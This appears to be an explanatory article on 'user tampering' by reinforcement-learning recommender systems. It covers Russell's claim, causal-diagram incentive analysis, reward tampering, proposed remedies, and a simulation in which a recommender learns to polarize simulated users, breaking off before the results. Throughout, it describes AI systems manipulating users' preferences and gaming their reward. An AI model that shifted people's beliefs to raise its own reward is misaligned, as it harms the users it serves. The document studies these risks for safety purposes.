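# User Tampering by Reinforcement-Learning Recommender Systems

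## How recommender systems learn, and the claim that they steer users

User tampering is when a recommender system changes what its users like or believe, through the items it shows them, to get more reward later. The term comes from AI-safety research and applies mainly to recommenders built with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. Whether any commercial recommender does this is an open question.

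Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, define a recommender as an algorithm that takes a large set of items and determines which of them a user will see. The Facebook News Feed, the YouTube homepage and Google News all fit the definition.

### How a feed comes together

A large platform has too many items to examine each one whenever somebody opens the app, so it narrows them down in stages. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes moderation as the first stage, which removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then picks promising items from the rest. That pool can contain billions of items, so this step must use little computation per item and cannot examine any of them in depth. A ranking model then scores each candidate on the estimated value of showing it to this user in this situation, and the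 system orders the items by score. According to Google's course on recommendation systems, candidate generation at YouTube reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. Scoring then selects about ten items for display, and a final re-ranking step can adjust the order, for example to keep one topic from filling the page.

Platforms need a measure of "value" that a computer can use, and they mostly use engagement, meaning clicks, likes, watch time and return visits. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, trace this to an assumption that what people do reveals what they want. They think the assumption is mistaken, noting that many users seem to regret the time they spend on these platforms. That is a serious complaint, but it differs from user tampering, because a feed that plays to someone's impulses can serve that person badly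 without changing their tastes.

### Three ways to learn what to show

The simplest method is to predict how a user will respond to each item. Engineers train a model on logs of which items users saw and how they responded, so that it can estimate, for example, the probability of a click or the expected viewing time. The system combines these estimates into a ranking score. Training rewards accurate predictions of each logged response separately.

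A model trained to predict users' responses can miss things they like, because the platform only collects responses to the items it chose to show. If the model wrongly scores gardening videos low for some user, that user never sees one, and the platform never collects the data that would correct the mistake. A contextual bandit addresses this problem. On each visit, it takes in a context, such as the user's history and the time of day, picks an item, and records the reward for that item alone. It occasionally picks an item it is unsure about in order to learn from the response. However, it counts only the immediate reward and ignores any effect its choice has on the user's later visits.

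RL over a sequence drops that last simplification and credits an item with later rewards as well as its immediate one. There are good reasons to want this. For example, an article explaining the background to a trial may draw few clicks on the day it appears but bring readers back every morning for a month to follow the case. An RL system can learn the value of such an article, which a bandit that counts clicks will underestimate.

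The distinction between RL and other recommender systems is not sharp. A model trained to predict whether a user will come back within a week takes future behavior into account, though it would not usually be called RL. For user tampering, the important property of any system is its horizon, meaning how far ahead the rewards counted in training reach.

### The feed as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually write down the sequential version of the problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts, which for a news feed look roughly like this:

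- **States**: what the system has on record about the reader at a given moment, such as which articles it has shown and which the reader clicked.
- **Actions**: the articles it could show next.
- **Transitions**: for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. Show this reader a piece on the budget, and with probability 0.3 the record gains a click, with probability 0.7 an ignored article.
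- **Reward**: a number for each step, for instance 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.
- **Discount factor**, written γ: a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a later reward counts against a present one.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The learner searches for the policy with the largest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. At γ = 0 only the first term remains, so the learner is myopic and has the same objective as a contextual bandit. At γ = 0.9 a click ten steps away still counts about a third as much as a click now.

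The list does not include the reader's actual tastes. The system has a record of clicks, but two readers with identical records may like quite different things. Tastes affect the transitions by determining how likely each click is. An article that changes a reader's tastes therefore changes the odds of every later click, and a learner with γ above 0 can learn to exploit that without an explicit model of what the reader likes.

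A hypothetical example shows how the best choice of articles can depend on the discount factor γ. Suppose a reader clicks on 30% of familiar articles and only 10% of provocative ones, but being shown a single provocative article makes her permanently more partisan, so that she then clicks on 50% of partisan articles. If the recommender keeps showing her familiar articles, its expected discounted total of clicks is 0.3/(1 − γ). If it shows her one provocative article and then only partisan ones, the total is 0.1 + 0.5γ/(1 − γ).

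| γ | Serve present tastes | Provoke once, then serve new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 3.00 | 4.60 |

Showing the provocative article is the better choice only when γ is above 0.5. This result depends just as much on the assumption that the article changes the reader. If it left her unchanged, showing it would be the worse choice at every value of γ.

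### Russell's claim and the origin of the term

The best-known statement of the worry is in *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing ...*, quotes the passage at length. Russell says that content-selection algorithms on social media typically aim to maximize click-through, the probability that the user clicks on the items presented. He argues that the solution is to change the user's preferences "so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to present items the user likes to click on. Predictable users are easier to supply with items they will click, and Russell says people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He concludes that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to raise its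 own reward. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

Russell made the same argument slightly more cautiously in the BBC's Reith Lectures, judging by the extract in the New Statesman (2021), where he said that users with more extreme preferences "seemed to be" more predictable. A 2019 *WIRED* article argued that adaptive reinforcement learning in news feeds, together with bots that amplify targeted messages, had increased political radicalism, according to CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), a notice from the Berkeley research centre with which Russell works. The article proposed that a regulator modelled on the US drug agency run trials of such algorithms before release. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, extends the worry beyond social media. Human preferences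 change with experience, so a machine built to satisfy them might gradually mould them into something easier to satisfy, much as propaganda does for those in power.

The passage leaves out two things the book's argument needs. First, Russell defines click-through in terms of the items now on the screen, and a system trained only on that gains nothing from what the user will like tomorrow. The argument needs clicks added up over time. Second, it needs a link between being predictable and clicking more, since someone who reliably ignores everything is perfectly predictable but produces no clicks. Russell presumably means that a predictable person has something they will reliably click on. This is plausible for a committed partisan, but it is a claim about people that would need checking.

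Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh named the phenomenon in a 2021 preprint. The revised version, *User tampering in reinforcement learning recommender systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023), appeared at a conference on AI, ethics and society in Montréal. It cites Russell's book and his Long Now Foundation talk on filter bubbles, *The purpose that we put into the machine*. Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering as the possibility that an RL-based recommender influences what its users think, through its choice of what to show them, because doing so increases long-run engagement. This definition states the long time horizon that Russell's passage only implies. They support the idea with a formal causal analysis and a simulation in which a recommender learns to polarize artificial users. The name echoes an older term, reward tampering, for a system that interferes with the process that computes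 its own reward.

### Influence, incentive and learned behaviour

Russell's passage contains three claims, and any of them could be true without the next.

The influence claim is that recommendations change people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) start from this claim in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, and point out that anyone who chooses a recommender to deploy is also implicitly choosing the states of mind it will induce. Such influence doesn't require RL, since a newspaper editor changes readers too. Testing the claim requires evidence about people, especially from experiments that give different feeds to randomly chosen groups and measure how the groups differ afterwards. Popular belief in this influence goes well beyond that evidence. In *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, Stray, Thorburn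 and Bengani (2023) describe the evidence that these phenomena exist as mixed, and Thorburn remarks that almost every paper seems to use a different definition.

Data on whole audiences can also mislead. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study cases where a system's own behaviour changes the data it receives. They distinguish a change in who the users are from a change in what a given user is interested in. A media outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract people with extreme views and drive off moderates. Its audience then looks more extreme, although no reader's views have changed. User tampering, as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, concerns changes in individual users.

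The incentive claim is that a recommender would earn more reward by changing people. Carroll and colleagues distinguish this incentive from influence and attribute it to training that optimizes over a long horizon. They argue that such training gives systems a direct incentive to manipulate users, for instance by shifting their preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Whether the claim holds for a given design depends partly on logic, because recommendations must be able to affect the user's tastes and, through them, a reward that training counts. Causal influence diagrams, which chart what affects what, are used to check this. It also depends partly on psychology, because the shift has to be achievable and the changed user has to yield more reward. A simulation can show that the reasoning holds in a model world, but the modeller decides how users in that world react.

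The learned-behaviour claim is that some actual recommender has learned to tamper with its users, so the evidence has to concern a particular trained system. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose comparing the learned policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two ever recommend differently, the system exploits user tampering. A researcher can train both policies in a simulation, but an outsider can't train either on a live platform. Even a general essay on the subject, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, had to draw on the academic literature, what it calls companies' minimal public documentation, and papers leaked by the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. The main evidence is therefore published designs, which show what training could reward but not what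 it produced.

The forum post questions this last claim. It grants that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users, but asks for evidence that this is happening now. It argues that making people more predictable seems hard, so for present algorithms the gain would probably be swamped by noise and by the much easier gain from serving the tastes people already have. It also distinguishes giving users information from changing their preferences. Introducing someone to a new YouTube channel may lead to many more views, and an algorithm may well learn to do it, but the viewer has learned about the channel without necessarily acquiring a new preference. The same is true of the trial article above. An RL system that acts to increase its users' future clicks is therefore not necessarily tampering with them.

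### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Changing its users can improve a recommender's performance even if the recommender is unable to learn this. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. They call it *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training experience, the learner would learn the behaviour at rates above chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The incentive is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

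In the earlier example with invented numbers, if the platform judges its feed by total clicks over a year, the incentive to provoke the reader is present because provocation would raise the total. If the engineers train the feed with γ = 0, the incentive should stay hidden, because training then counts only the immediate reward, which is 0.10 for a provocative article against 0.30 for the alternative. At γ = 0.9 the incentive is revealed, but the learner may still not pursue it. It may have too little data to connect a click in March with an article shown in January, or it may find a larger gain elsewhere. The forum author's doubt can be understood as the idea that in today's systems the incentive might be present and even revealed, but still not pursued.

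An incentive is present only relative to some measure of performance, and the platform's measure may differ from the learner's. Krueger and colleagues write in one place that myopic training hides an incentive that is present, and in another that myopic learners have no incentive to shift their users. These claims are consistent if performance means the year's clicks in the first and the next click in the second.

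Hiding an incentive is a limited safeguard. It removes the pressure to change users, but some change may still happen by accident. Krueger and colleagues mostly see this as an advantage, because rewarding a system for keeping preferences fixed would also discourage changes that come from good arguments or evidence. They worry more that engineers may not know that an incentive is hidden, or what hides it. A seemingly harmless change to training, such as adding an outer loop that compares several trained recommenders and copies the most successful, can reveal the incentive even if the reward stays the same.

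Testing for an incentive to steer users is difficult, because a recommender that leaves its users alone may just have had too little capacity, too little training or bad luck. Krueger and colleagues therefore built environments so simple that any revealed incentive should show up in behaviour.

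## The causal argument for an incentive to change users

Kasirzadeh and Evans use causal influence diagrams to check, before building a test environment, whether a recommender could gain by changing its users. Recommendations can change what people like, which affects what they click later, and training rewards those clicks. How much the recommender could gain this way is harder to determine, because it depends on numbers that the diagrams don't contain.

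### Drawing the feed as a diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node:

- Decision nodes, drawn as squares, are the choices the system makes. In a feed, each one is a recommendation.
- Outcome nodes, drawn as circles, are things that chance and the system's choices bring about, such as the platform's record of what the user clicked.
- Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, are the rewards.

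A solid arrow into an outcome or a reward means that the variable it starts from may affect that outcome or reward. A dashed arrow into a decision marks information the system has when it chooses. Arrows may not form a loop, so each time step has its own copy of every node.

Kasirzadeh and Evans start with the diagram that follows directly from the Markov decision process. The record at step t, Sₜ, informs the recommendation Aₜ, and the two together determine the next record, Sₜ₊₁. The reward Rₜ depends on the two records, and is 1 if the new one contains one more click than the old one. A recommendation therefore affects the reward only through the record. The designers want this because a good recommender should produce records full of successful recommendations.

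The paper calls this diagram naive, and gives an example to show why. Alice and Bob are students who have just joined a platform. It has recommended the same three articles on student politics to both, and both have clicked on all three. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The platform now recommends an article on federal politics to each. The naive diagram implies that they are equally likely to click, because their records are identical, but Alice is plainly more likely to.

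The diagram therefore needs a node for what the record leaves out. Kasirzadeh and Evans add a hidden variable, θ, for the user's actual interests, with an arrow from θₜ to the next record. They doubt that any practical redesign of the record would make θ unnecessary. They also add an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later interests, on the ground that what people read may change what they care about. This creates a new route from recommendation to reward:

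Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁

In words, today's post changes the user, the changed user responds differently to tomorrow's post, and that response earns tomorrow's reward.

The two new arrows are not equally well supported. The story of Alice and Bob is a good argument for the arrow from interests to clicks, but it isn't evidence about whether a recommendation changes either person's interests. If their interests were fixed for life, θ would still belong in the diagram, but no path would run from a recommendation through it. The case for an incentive to change users depends on the arrow from recommendations to interests, and Kasirzadeh and Evans claim only that this effect is possible.

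The timing of the arrows also matters, because a recommendation at step t changes the interests that affect the reward at step t + 1, but not those that affect the reward at step t. The new route therefore doesn't lead to any reward that a myopic learner optimises. But the modeller chooses what counts as one step, and Kasirzadeh and Evans allow a single action to be a whole bundle of articles. The first article in a bundle of ten can change how the user responds to the ninth. If training rewards the total clicks on the bundle, a learner that ignores everything after the bundle can still gain from that change.

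### When a diagram admits an incentive

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a useful notion of incentive must require both that a variable matters to the agent's reward and that the agent's decision can affect that variable. They use the example of a chess program, which would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately but usually has no move that would make this happen.

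Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn this into a definition. Take a problem with a single decision, and let U be the total reward and c the information available when the system decides. Pick some variable X, such as the user's opinions. Now suppose the system makes its best decision, but X takes the value X′ that it would have had under a different decision, while everything else goes on as before. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, this changes the expected reward:

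E[U(X′) | c] ≠ E[U | c]

In the thought experiment, the system shows a user a post she agrees with in her feed, and the post gets its usual clicks, but her opinions develop as if she had seen a post she disagreed with. If this changes the expected total number of clicks, the choice of post affects clicks partly through her opinions, and the system has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

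Checking this for a real system would require knowing all the probabilities involved. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram alone is enough for a weaker conclusion. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a path of arrows from the decision through X to a reward. Without such a path, the decision cannot affect the reward through X, whatever the probabilities are. For any diagram with such a path, they show how to choose probabilities so that the incentive exists.

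Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that picks a series of posts to maximize clicks. Their diagram includes the user's opinions both before and after she sees the posts. The system would benefit if the original opinions were different, but it has no control incentive on them because they are settled before it decides. The later opinions lie on a path from the posts to the clicks, so it can have a control incentive on them. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user may be easier to predict, so the system might get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions. This is close to Russell's argument and depends on the same factual premise about predictable people.

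The test is for a single decision, but a feed makes many. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) fix the policy that the system expects to follow later, which leaves one open decision at a time. The test then applies at each step, and the path through θ in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram passes it.

A diagram admits an incentive if at least one set of numbers compatible with the arrows would produce it. As Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) explain in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another, not that it does. A diagram can therefore prove that an agent has no reason to influence something, but never that it has one. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that the incentive on θ is "clearly present" in their diagram, but strictly speaking, the diagram only fails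 to rule it out. Nor can a diagram show how strong an incentive is, as *Agent Incentives* acknowledges.

### An example with numbers

A numerical example makes the difference between a possible incentive and an actual one easier to see. Suppose a user clicks on posts from her own political side with probability 0.4 and on posts from the opposing side with probability 0.1. Opposing posts annoy her and make her more partisan, so each one permanently multiplies her own-side click rate by 1.1, up to a maximum of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans use these click rates and this maximum for a strongly partisan simulated user. The fixed multiplier and the permanence of the change are assumptions made for this example.

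The system makes 30 recommendations, and its objective is to maximize clicks. If it shows posts from the side the user opposes at all, it should show them first, so that every later post from the user's own side is more likely to be clicked.

| Opposed posts shown first | Own-side click rate afterwards | Expected clicks over 30 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 14.7 |
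| 5 | 0.64 | 16.6 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 17.9 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 17.3 |

The best plan is to show seven posts from the opposing side and then 23 from the user's own side, which gets about 18 clicks instead of 12. The system gives up clicks for almost a quarter of the session to change the user, and then gets more clicks because of the change. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a learning agent finds a similar strategy.

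The incentive to change users depends on the session length, which is 30 steps here. An opposed post loses 0.3 expected clicks now and adds 0.04 expected clicks to each later own-side post. It takes eight later posts to make up the loss, so in a session of eight posts or fewer the system does best not to try to change the user. The incentive also depends on the discount factor. If the session has no end, the first opposed post increases total discounted clicks only when 0.04γ/(1 − γ) is greater than 0.3, which requires a γ above about 0.88. The gain is small just above that value. At γ = 0.9, the best plan is six opposed posts, and it beats serving the user's present tastes by only about 6%.

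The size of the effect on the user matters as much. If m is the multiplier and T is the number of posts in the session, the system gains from showing the first opposed post when m is greater than 1 + 0.75/(T − 1). For 30 posts that is about 1.026, so the system would gain from an effect of 3% per post but not from one of 2%. Showing several opposed posts in a row raises the threshold slightly. For 300 posts the threshold falls to about 1.0025, so a system that counts rewards over a long enough stretch can gain from effects on users too small for anybody to notice.

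Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version of this. They consider an agent that can take an action that irreversibly changes a person's preferences. The agent's reward at each step depends on the person's preferences at that step, which is how they interpret clicks. If the average reward the agent could earn after the change exceeds the best average available without it by any fixed margin, then all optimal policies make the change when the horizon is long enough, because the agent eventually recovers any reward it lost in making the change.

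That theorem and the example above both depend heavily on the condition that there is no way back. Suppose instead that the user calms down, and the increase in her click rate fades a little with each post. An opposed post then brings in 0.04 of a click on the next own-side post and less on each one after that. If more than about 13% of the increase fades at each step, these gains never add up to the 0.3 of a click lost by showing the opposed post, however long the horizon. So experiments need to measure how long any effect lasts as well as its size.

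The same figures also show that an instrumental control incentive can exist even when no optimal system would act on it. With a multiplier of 1.01 over 30 posts, which is below the threshold, the best policy is to show only own-side posts, for 12 expected clicks. If the system shows an own-side post first but the user's opinions turn out as if she had seen an opposed one, her click rate on the other 29 posts is 0.404 and the expected total is about 12.12. The totals differ, so the formal definition is met. But the system can change her opinions only by showing an opposed post, which loses more clicks than it gains. The definition deliberately leaves out that loss because it isolates the part of the effect that runs through opinions.

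The causal diagram allows for the incentive whatever the multiplier is, and the incentive exists if opposed posts have any effect on the user's later clicks. But acting on it increases the recommender's reward only when the multiplier is above 1.026. The worry about recommenders concerns this last condition.

### Learnable tampering and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use two definitions to separate what a system could learn from what it has learned. Under Definition 1, user tampering is "learnable" for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect at least one of the variables θₜ. An instrumental goal requires that the agent can cause some event and that the event increases its expected reward, so a path in a causal diagram is not enough.

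Definition 1 is somewhat unclear about the middle case in the example, where the multiplier is 1.01. A more partisan user brings in more clicks, so making her partisan might count as an instrumental goal. But the total falls once the clicks lost by showing her the opposed posts are included. Kasirzadeh and Evans do not say which calculation they intend. Only the second fits the word "learnable", because a good learning algorithm would find no benefit in making her partisan at 1.01.

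"User Tampering by Reinforcement-Learning Recommender Systems" concludes that tampering is learnable in almost all leading RL recommenders, which goes further than its argument allows. The causal diagram represents those systems fairly, and it shows that none of their designs rules out tampering. But whether tampering would raise a particular system's reward depends on how its users respond, how long the effect lasts and how far ahead training counts clicks, none of which the diagram specifies.

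Definition 2 compares the policy a recommender has learned, π, with the policy it would have learned if recommendations did not affect later preferences, π′, as in the previous section. The recommender "exploits" user tampering if the two policies differ in any state. In the example, π′ always shows own-side posts, while π starts with opposed ones. With a multiplier of 1.01, both policies always show own-side posts, so there is no exploitation, which is the right result. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, Definition 1 is closest to an incentive that is present, because it does not depend on the learner's capacity or data, and Definition 2 is closest to an incentive that is pursued.

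The comparison with π′ is a good idea because it isolates the influence on users from everything else a recommender learns. But Definition 2 is too broad as written. Training involves chance, so two runs in the same world will often produce policies that differ in a few states. One such difference meets the definition, even in a state that no real user reaches. A workable version would have to compare many runs and test whether policies differ more between worlds than between runs in the same world.

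A harder problem is that the definition covers good reasons for taking the user's future into account. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can show clickbait, which gets more engagement today but leaves users disillusioned with its recommendations. A myopic system always shows clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it to keep users' trust. If the long-horizon system were trained in a world where recommendations change nothing about the user, clickbait would not reduce later engagement, so π′ would show it. The actual policy therefore differs from π′, and if a user's trust in the feed is one of the beliefs that make up θ, the recommender that avoids clickbait counts as exploiting user tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so it is hard to see why trust would not count. The earlier point about telling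 users of a new channel has the same problem, since information changes beliefs.

Definition 2 is therefore a test for whether a system uses its influence on users, but not for whether that use is objectionable. Judging that requires looking at what the policy does to people.

### Tampering with the user or with the reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that changing a user is a different problem from reward tampering, so recommender designers can't simply borrow the remedies other researchers had already proposed for reward tampering. They argue that most of those remedies fail when the problem is changing a user.

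Everitt and colleagues illustrate the older problem, reward-function tampering, with a small grid world. An agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function at first mistakenly rewards it for collecting rocks. Visiting the user corrects the reward function. Two other tiles switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them. An ordinary RL agent sets both rewards to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. It has changed the rule that turns outcomes into reward, while the designers' intention has stayed the same.

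In a recommender, the reward function does not change. A click is worth 1 both before and after the system has made a user more partisan. The user is part of the environment, and changing her alters how likely she is to click. In the Markov decision process, θ is a hidden parameter of the transitions, not of the reward function, so Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering a form of transition tampering. The grid world also differs in having a fixed intended reward function, which the agent cannot change and with which its behaviour can be compared. A user's interests provide no such fixed standard, because the recommendations help to shape them.

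Other classifications are also reasonable. Everitt and colleagues mention Russell's hypothesis about social media and say that, if it is true and the intended task is to serve useful content, algorithms are already tampering with their reward process. Carroll and colleagues treat a person's changing preferences as a changing reward function. Which description fits depends on whether "the reward" means the platform's count of clicks or the user's judgement of what she sees. The practical question is whether the remedies' assumptions hold, which depends more on the arrows in the causal diagram than on the name.

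Three of the remedies for reward-function tampering work as follows:

- The agent judges future outcomes by its current reward function, and foresees that a changed one would change its own later behaviour. It then has a reason to keep the reward function as it is.
- The agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. It has nothing to gain by corrupting the evidence.
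- The agent judges outcomes by the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some harmless default policy.

All three assume that the reward parameters are "uninformative" about what happens next in the world. For recommenders, Kasirzadeh and Evans take this to mean a diagram with no arrow from the user's interests to the next record. But recommenders depend on that arrow, because interests affect clicks and clicks go into the record. If an engineer removed clicks from the record to satisfy the assumption, the learner could no longer connect its recommendations with their success, so RL would have nothing to learn from.

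The verdict seems too harsh on the last of the three. The accompanying proof no longer applies, but a feed could still be scored by what the user would have wanted under some harmless policy, and Carroll and colleagues have proposed a very similar method for recommenders.

A fourth remedy does not need the assumption about information. The agent plans as though its current reward function were permanent, even if the designers will change it. Its plans ignore any change, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing one. In the grid world, such an agent neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds. This remedy still requires the reward function to be "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A user's tastes are not private, because they also affect the world through her clicks. To apply the remedy, a designer has to use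 the platform's model of her tastes in place of her actual tastes.

### Rewarding clicks that a frozen model predicts

*Agent Incentives* proposes that designers train a model of what the user likes, stop updating it, and reward the recommender for the clicks the model predicts instead of the clicks that happen. The user's opinions may still shift as she reads, but the shift no longer affects the reward, so the diagram has no path from recommendation through opinions to reward. The path through predicted clicks remains, so the system still has an incentive to show her things she likes.

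With the figures above, a frozen model predicts a click probability of 0.4 for every own-side post and 0.1 for every opposed post throughout the session. Thirty own-side posts get 12 predicted clicks. Provoking the user with seven opposed posts before showing 23 own-side ones lowers the total to 9.9. The same sequence gets nearly 18 when training counts real clicks.

The model must predict what the original user would do. If engineers train it on logs from sessions in which people saw opposed posts and then clicked more on their own side, a model that takes earlier posts into account will learn that pattern and predict a higher click rate after opposed posts. The recommender can then get more reward by provoking users again, this time through the model's predictions. Everitt and colleagues recognize this danger and suggest training the model to predict the clicks that each post would get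 if the platform offered it on its own. This is difficult because an established platform's logs come mostly from people who have already been using its feed.

Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a different difficulty, which is that people also change without a recommender's influence. If someone becomes interested in politics by herself, she will start clicking on the occasional political article, but a system that relies on an old model of her tastes will serve her poorly by continuing to show her very few. Keeping a sufficiently detailed model current without letting it depend on her behaviour is even harder than learning it.

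One remedy is to update the model from time to time, but this restores the incentive if the recommender's training takes the updates into account, because making the user more partisan now will raise the predicted clicks after the next update. Having the agent ignore future changes to its reward avoids this, because the model can follow the user while each plan assumes that the current model will last. But the updated model still cannot distinguish changes in the user that the feed caused, even by accident, from changes with other causes. Carroll and colleagues add that repeated updates may not free a user whom the system has settled in a particular taste, since that user may confirm the taste at each update.

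They also show that judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences is not neutral. One of their cases, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would be unhappy as one. An assistant that scores everything by his initial preferences will encourage him to take up poetry, and will keep encouraging him after he comes to hate it. Maximizing his initial preferences therefore turns him into someone who rejects them. A feed could do the same to someone who asks for only serious news and can't stand it a month later, while the feed's frozen model of the user still predicts clicks.

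This does not contradict the result in *Agent Incentives*, because the two papers define incentives differently. A control incentive requires the change in the person to be a means to more reward. The poet's change of heart is only a by-product, since it brings the assistant no reward. Carroll and colleagues count an incentive for influence whenever, under every optimal policy, the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. Using a frozen model can therefore remove the control incentive but leave the incentive for influence.

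In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues had already called initial preferences a "very crude" standard, and proposed comparing a feed with the way the user's tastes would have shifted naturally. They approximate this natural shift with a recommender that picks items at random. The woman who discovers politics by herself is no longer a problem under this standard, since she would have done so with the random feed too. They acknowledge that the standard is cautious and will penalize some harmless changes. In the later paper, Carroll and colleagues add that a recommender held to it would not try to help people develop further than they would have unaided, which is the purpose of an educational feed, and that it can still reward unwanted influence. When they forbid any departure from the natural course, doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of their examples.

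Removing the incentive completely would not stop a recommender from affecting its users. Farquhar and colleagues propose path-specific objectives, which reward only the effects that bypass the user's preferences, but they note that the agent may still shift those preferences systematically as a side effect. They consider this acceptable if preferences are "stable", meaning that influence not aimed at changing them is unlikely to do harm. Their example is a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be stable in this way, since most people can think for themselves and are influenced in many directions. They offer this as a hypothesis, and regard proving that any such system is stable as an open problem.

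## A simulated recommender that learns to polarize its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested their causal argument on a small simulated news platform, where seeing opposing views makes users more partisan. They trained a recommender to maximize clicks. It learned to show every partisan user posts from the other side for part of the session, then switch to posts from the user's own side, which the user now clicked on more often.

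### The simulated platform

The platform offers posts from three sources: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. An episode consists of 30 recommendations to a single user. At each step the recommender picks a source, and the user either clicks on the post or ignores it. Each user has three click probabilities, one per source, which together make up the hidden variable θ from the causal diagram. At the start of each training episode, the program picks one of these five users at random:

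| User | Left-wing posts | Centrist posts | Right-wing posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The program also simulates how recommendations affect users. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the program multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a "polarization factor". Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way. The factor is a random number between 1.01 and 1.10, with an average of 1.055. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research in which people who saw a lot of content from the opposing political wing often became more polarized.

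In the appendix, Kasirzadeh and Evans state the rule more generally. The factor only has to average more than 1, and click probabilities can rise to 1. In the experiment, they capped the probabilities at 0.75 because they thought it unrealistic for anyone to click on every post from their own side.

Any effect a post has on a user happens as soon as she sees it, even if she doesn't click, and never fades. Centrist posts and posts from a user's own side don't change her, and no post changes a centrist user.

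The recommender has no access to θ or to a user's political label. For each source, it records only how many posts it has shown the user and how many the user has clicked, which gives six counts in total. It earns a reward of 1 for each click. The discount factor γ is 0.999, so a click on the last post of the session counts for about 97% as much as a click on the first.

### How Q-learning finds a delayed reward

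Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning, one of the oldest RL algorithms. In its simplest form it keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every record s and every action a. The number estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a now and the best available actions afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves one entry of the table slightly towards what just happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

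Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the new record, and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose the table gives 10.5 for showing a right-wing post to a user who has clicked on several left-wing ones. The recommender shows the post and gets no click, so it earns no reward. If the best entry for the new record is 11.0 and α is 0.1, the estimate still rises from 10.5 to about 10.55, because the post led to a more valuable record.

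The new record can be more valuable because one of its six counts is the number of right-wing posts shown so far. On average, left-wing users with a high count have become more partisan and click more on left-wing posts later in the session. Over many episodes, the table comes to reflect this.

This table is manageable, with about 1.6 million possible records in which the recommender still has a choice to make and three actions for each. A real platform would have far too many records for a table, so designers of large systems use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the values. Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately avoided deep Q-learning because they wanted to know whether a policy that tampers with users could outperform a harmless one. They point out that simple Q-learning provably converges towards the best policy, whereas a neural network might settle on a good, harmless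 policy even if a better one that tampers with users existed.

That guarantee doesn't strictly apply to this simulation. The proof assumes that the current record determines the probabilities of what happens next, but here two users with identical counts can have different click probabilities, as Alice and Bob did. The counts also leave out the order of events, which matters because clicks on left-wing posts mean something different before and after a run of right-wing posts. The learned policy may therefore not be optimal. The recommender still learned to polarize its users, but that alone doesn't prove that polarizing them was the best policy.

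### The learned strategy

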